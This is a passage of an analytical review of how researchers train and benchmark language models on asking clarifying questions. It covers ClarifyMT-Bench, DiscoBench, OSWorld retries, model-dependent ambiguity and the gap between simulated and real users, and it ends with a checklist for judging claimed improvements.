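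Training can also make a model ask too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, the model in one GRPO training run stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations, even when it needed one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models with patient or impatient simulated users. With a fixed number of questions, training raised the share of the user's unstated intent that the models recovered, from 27.7% to between 76% and 78%. When the models could choose how many questions to ask a patient user, the one trained with patient users got about two fewer questions answered than under the fixed number, and the one trained with impatient users got about five fewer. A developer could therefore train a model to write good questions but use a separate calculation to decide whether to ask them, with a penalty for asking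 that can change with the user and the task.

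## Testing whether a model asks well

A test of clarifying questions should measure whether users get what they wanted, whether the model asks only when it needs to, whether each question helps, and how much work the exchange gives the user. A developer can easily improve any one of these in ways that make the others worse.

Suppose 30 of 100 requests are ambiguous, each with two equally likely meanings. The model always answers correctly once the intended meaning is clear, and users always answer its questions. One version of the model never asks a clarifying question, one always asks, and a selective one asks on 24 of the 30 ambiguous requests and 7 of the 70 clear ones.

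| Measure | Never asks | Always asks | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered as the user intended | 85% | 100% | 97% |
| Ambiguous requests it asked about | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear requests it answered directly | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Questions that changed the result | – | 15% | 39% |
| Questions per 100 requests | 0 | 100 | 31 |

The version that always asks has the highest success rate and never misses an ambiguous request. The version that never asks is perfect on clear requests and takes none of the user's time. If each question lowers the value of the result by 0.1, the average scores are 0.85 for never asking, 0.90 for always asking and 0.94 for asking selectively. If each question lowers it by 0.2, always asking scores lowest, at 0.80.

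The share of correct decisions about whether to ask depends on how many requests are ambiguous. Here, 30 of the 100 requests are ambiguous, so a model that never asks scores 70% and one that always asks scores 30%. The scores would swap if 70 were ambiguous.

### Conversations with difficult users

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested ten models on conversations in which the user's reply to a clarifying question may not help. They started with 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question. A language model then continued each conversation six times, each time as a different type of user, which gave 6,120 conversations of two or three turns. The six types reply precisely, vaguely, off topic, with a contradiction or with a factual error, or refuse to clarify. The tested model should generally answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and it should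 ask again after any of the other four.

The first two rows of the table show what fixed habits would score under these rules.

| Model | Precise reply (should answer) | Refusal (should answer) | Other four replies (should ask) | Average over six users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Always asks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 44.5% | 57.9% |
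| o3 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 92.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4% | 39.0% | 88.4% | 77.1% |

A model that always asked for clarification would score higher than o3. Gemini kept asking 85.5% of the users who had refused to clarify, though its average looks respectable.

Luo and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that models tend to answer too early, especially as conversations get longer. Eight of the ten models made mistakes more often when they should have answered than when they should have asked. The decline over longer conversations may come from the scoring. For o3, the reported accuracy is 71.8% at the first turn and 46.1% at the second, which is the product of 71.8% and the 64.2% in the table. The same calculation works for all ten models to within a percentage point. The second-turn score therefore seems to require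 both decisions to be right, so it would fall even if the model were equally accurate at each turn.

The benchmark also includes a method, ClarifyAgent, that raises Qwen-2.5-7B's average from 57.9% to 88.0%. One of its steps is to guess which of the six kinds of user the model is talking to. Since the kind of user largely determines the right decision, this step gives the method an advantage it wouldn't have with real people. Without this step, the average was 81.5%.

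GPT-4.1 rated the quality of a sample of the questions from 0 to 5. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.66, which is too low to rely on them for judging individual questions.

### Ambiguity in the middle of a search

A request can look clear until the model is halfway through the task. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, that agents answer by searching the web in several steps. The researchers began with clear questions and made them ambiguous or wrong at 463 points. For example, one question identified a video game by the prize it had won, and they changed this to say only that the game "won an award", which is true of two games by the same studio. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find its publisher and continue without noticing the mistake. If the agent asks instead, the simulated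 user names the prize.

One of DiscoBench's scores, detection F1, combines the share of ambiguous points where the agent asked the right question with the share of its questions that came at ambiguous points. Another is the share of the agent's questions that were on target and led to a correct next step. The table shows five of the eleven agents, none of which was warned that the questions they were given might be ambiguous.

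| Agent | Final answers right | Detection F1 | Questions on target that led to progress | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 61.9% | 89.2% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 48.9% | 88.3% | 0.58 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 39.6% | 60.7% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 16.0% | 89.5% | 0.07 |

Qwen3.6-Max's questions were more useful than those of the other ten agents, but it got the fewest final answers right. It asked only about 15 questions in the whole test, although the average task had more than two ambiguous points.

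Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity raised the average detection score from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions but got slightly fewer answers right. Ambiguity still accounts for much of the difficulty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81.0% right on the original, clear questions.

Tao and colleagues also compared what nine agents did at 146 ambiguous points that all of them reached. Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of these points on average. Those that guessed after at most three searches got past 56.5%, and those that guessed after more searches got past 51.9%. They conclude that agents often notice several candidates but keep searching when they should ask. This is plausible, but the agents chose when to ask, and they may have searched longest at the hardest points. Having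 agents ask at randomly chosen points would give a fairer estimate of how much a question helps. The comparison may also favor asking because the researchers wrote each of the user's clues to resolve the ambiguity.

### What a clarification adds to another attempt

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much clearer instructions help agents that operate desktop software. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld, where a program checks the final state of the computer, and ran each task three times in four ways:

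- with the original instruction
- with an instruction that GPT-5 had rewritten to state what the program checks
- with up to five retries, each after a message saying only that the attempt had failed
- with up to five retries, each after specific feedback from a simulated user

The first figure in each cell is the average success rate over the three runs, and the second is the share of tasks that succeeded in all three.

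| Agent | Original | Clarified instruction | Bare retry | Retry with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.0% / 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 77.4% / 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 62.3% / 49.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

Retrying without feedback is a valuable control. Feedback raised GPT-5's average success by 15.4 points over the original instruction, but a retry alone raised it by 6.9, so the content of the feedback added 8.5 points. It added 4.2 points for Claude and 10.4 for Kimi. Clarifying the instruction beforehand worked better than retrying for GPT-5 but worse for Kimi.

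The agents didn't have to notice any ambiguity or ask a question. The rewritten instructions and the feedback both drew on the grading criteria, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what good questions could achieve. In one task, the user asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". The agent turned off a screen-dimming setting, but the grading program checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The simulated user then gave the agent that setting's exact name and the required value. Few real users could do this, and some would have been happy with the first result.

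Another instruction asked for five addresses, but the grading program accepted only three, so the "clarified" version asked for three. An agent that followed it would pass the test but give the user fewer addresses than they wanted. The researchers did correct 25 rewritten instructions by hand, 20 because the rewrite made the task impossible and five because it made the task too easy.

### When a question is ambiguous for one model but not another

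The designers of these tests decide in advance which questions need clarification. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that this should depend on the model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model has to choose between these answers only if it knows both.

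The researchers define a question's world ambiguity as the number of valid answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can give. They measure model ambiguity by giving the model a clear version of the question for each meaning and checking whether it reliably gives the right answer. A model that can give no valid answer should decline, one that can give only one should give it, and one that can give several should ask a clarifying question.

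Larger models could generally give more of the valid answers, so more questions in the same test are ambiguous for them. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance when the labels depended on the model. This variation between models also complicates comparisons such as Su and Cardie's, which used fixed labels to show that models recognise ambiguity without asking about it.

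Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, works without reference answers. It has the model list possible answers, write a clear question for each one and answer that question several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. In seven of twelve comparisons, CircleClar was better than the alternatives at recovering the set of answers a model could give. But it can't detect a false answer that the model repeats consistently.

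The rule for when to ask is also less convincing from the user's side. Suppose a model recognises that there are two films but can name the voice actor only for the 2016 one, and the user is equally likely to mean either. A right answer scores 1, admitting ignorance scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If a wrong answer also scores 0, answering immediately averages 0.5 and asking averages 0.4, so the model should answer, as the rule prescribes. If a wrong answer scores −1, answering averages 0 but asking still averages 0.4, because the model can admit ignorance to a user who meant the 1967 film instead of misleading them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out meanings the model can recognise but not answer.

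A test could avoid much of this problem by scoring the final result and the user's effort instead of checking each decision against a fixed label. A question would then raise the score only if it helped the model being tested serve that particular user.

### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user replies at once, has a definite goal and may know the expected answer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how much such differences from real users matter. They had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer across 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent helps airline and retail customers. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

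The 31 simulators tended to be more cooperative than people and to give more information at the start. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. In a small trial, prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like a real customer lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

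These differences could bias a test of clarifying questions in either direction. A user who supplies every detail at the start leaves the agent less to ask about, while a user who answers every question fully makes asking look more useful than it is.

The people in the study also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of them may have missed mistakes, but the score is a poor measure of whether users think they got what they wanted.

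*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. When only the model playing the customer changed, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A reported gain of a few points could therefore disappear if a different model played the customer.

The researchers then had people from four countries do 18 of the tasks with the agent. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Chance probably explains part of the difference between the simulated and human results. The researchers grouped the tasks by only five simulated runs, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better when it tries again.

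The gap between groups of people is harder to explain this way, because both groups did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results were also further from the second group's than the first's. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers attributed 62.2% of failures to the user when the user was a person and 40.0% when it was a simulator. A developer who relied on simulated conversations would see too few of the misunderstandings that a good question might prevent.

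Participants in both studies followed written instructions, so they, like the simulators, knew what they were supposed to want. Neither study shows how simulators compare with people who are still deciding what they want. Both studies also concern customer service, although *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks as well.

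### A checklist for claimed improvements

Before accepting that a model has become better at asking, a reader can check the following:

- The report compares the model with versions that never ask, always ask, and ask equally often but at random.
- The test includes clear requests, some of which look ambiguous, and gives separate error rates for clear and ambiguous ones.
- Success means that the user got what they wanted. If an LLM judge decides this, people have checked its verdicts, since such judges can overlook fixes that came from feedback.
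- The results count what the user has to read, write and correct, as well as the number of questions.
- The comparison model had the same number of attempts and as much computation.
- The simulated user didn't know the answer. If irrelevant questions raise the success rate as much as the model's own, the simulator is probably leaking it.
- The gain holds with a simulator that played no part in training, and over repeated runs.
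- Real people have tried a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend this as a cheaper alternative to repeating every simulated conversation with a person.
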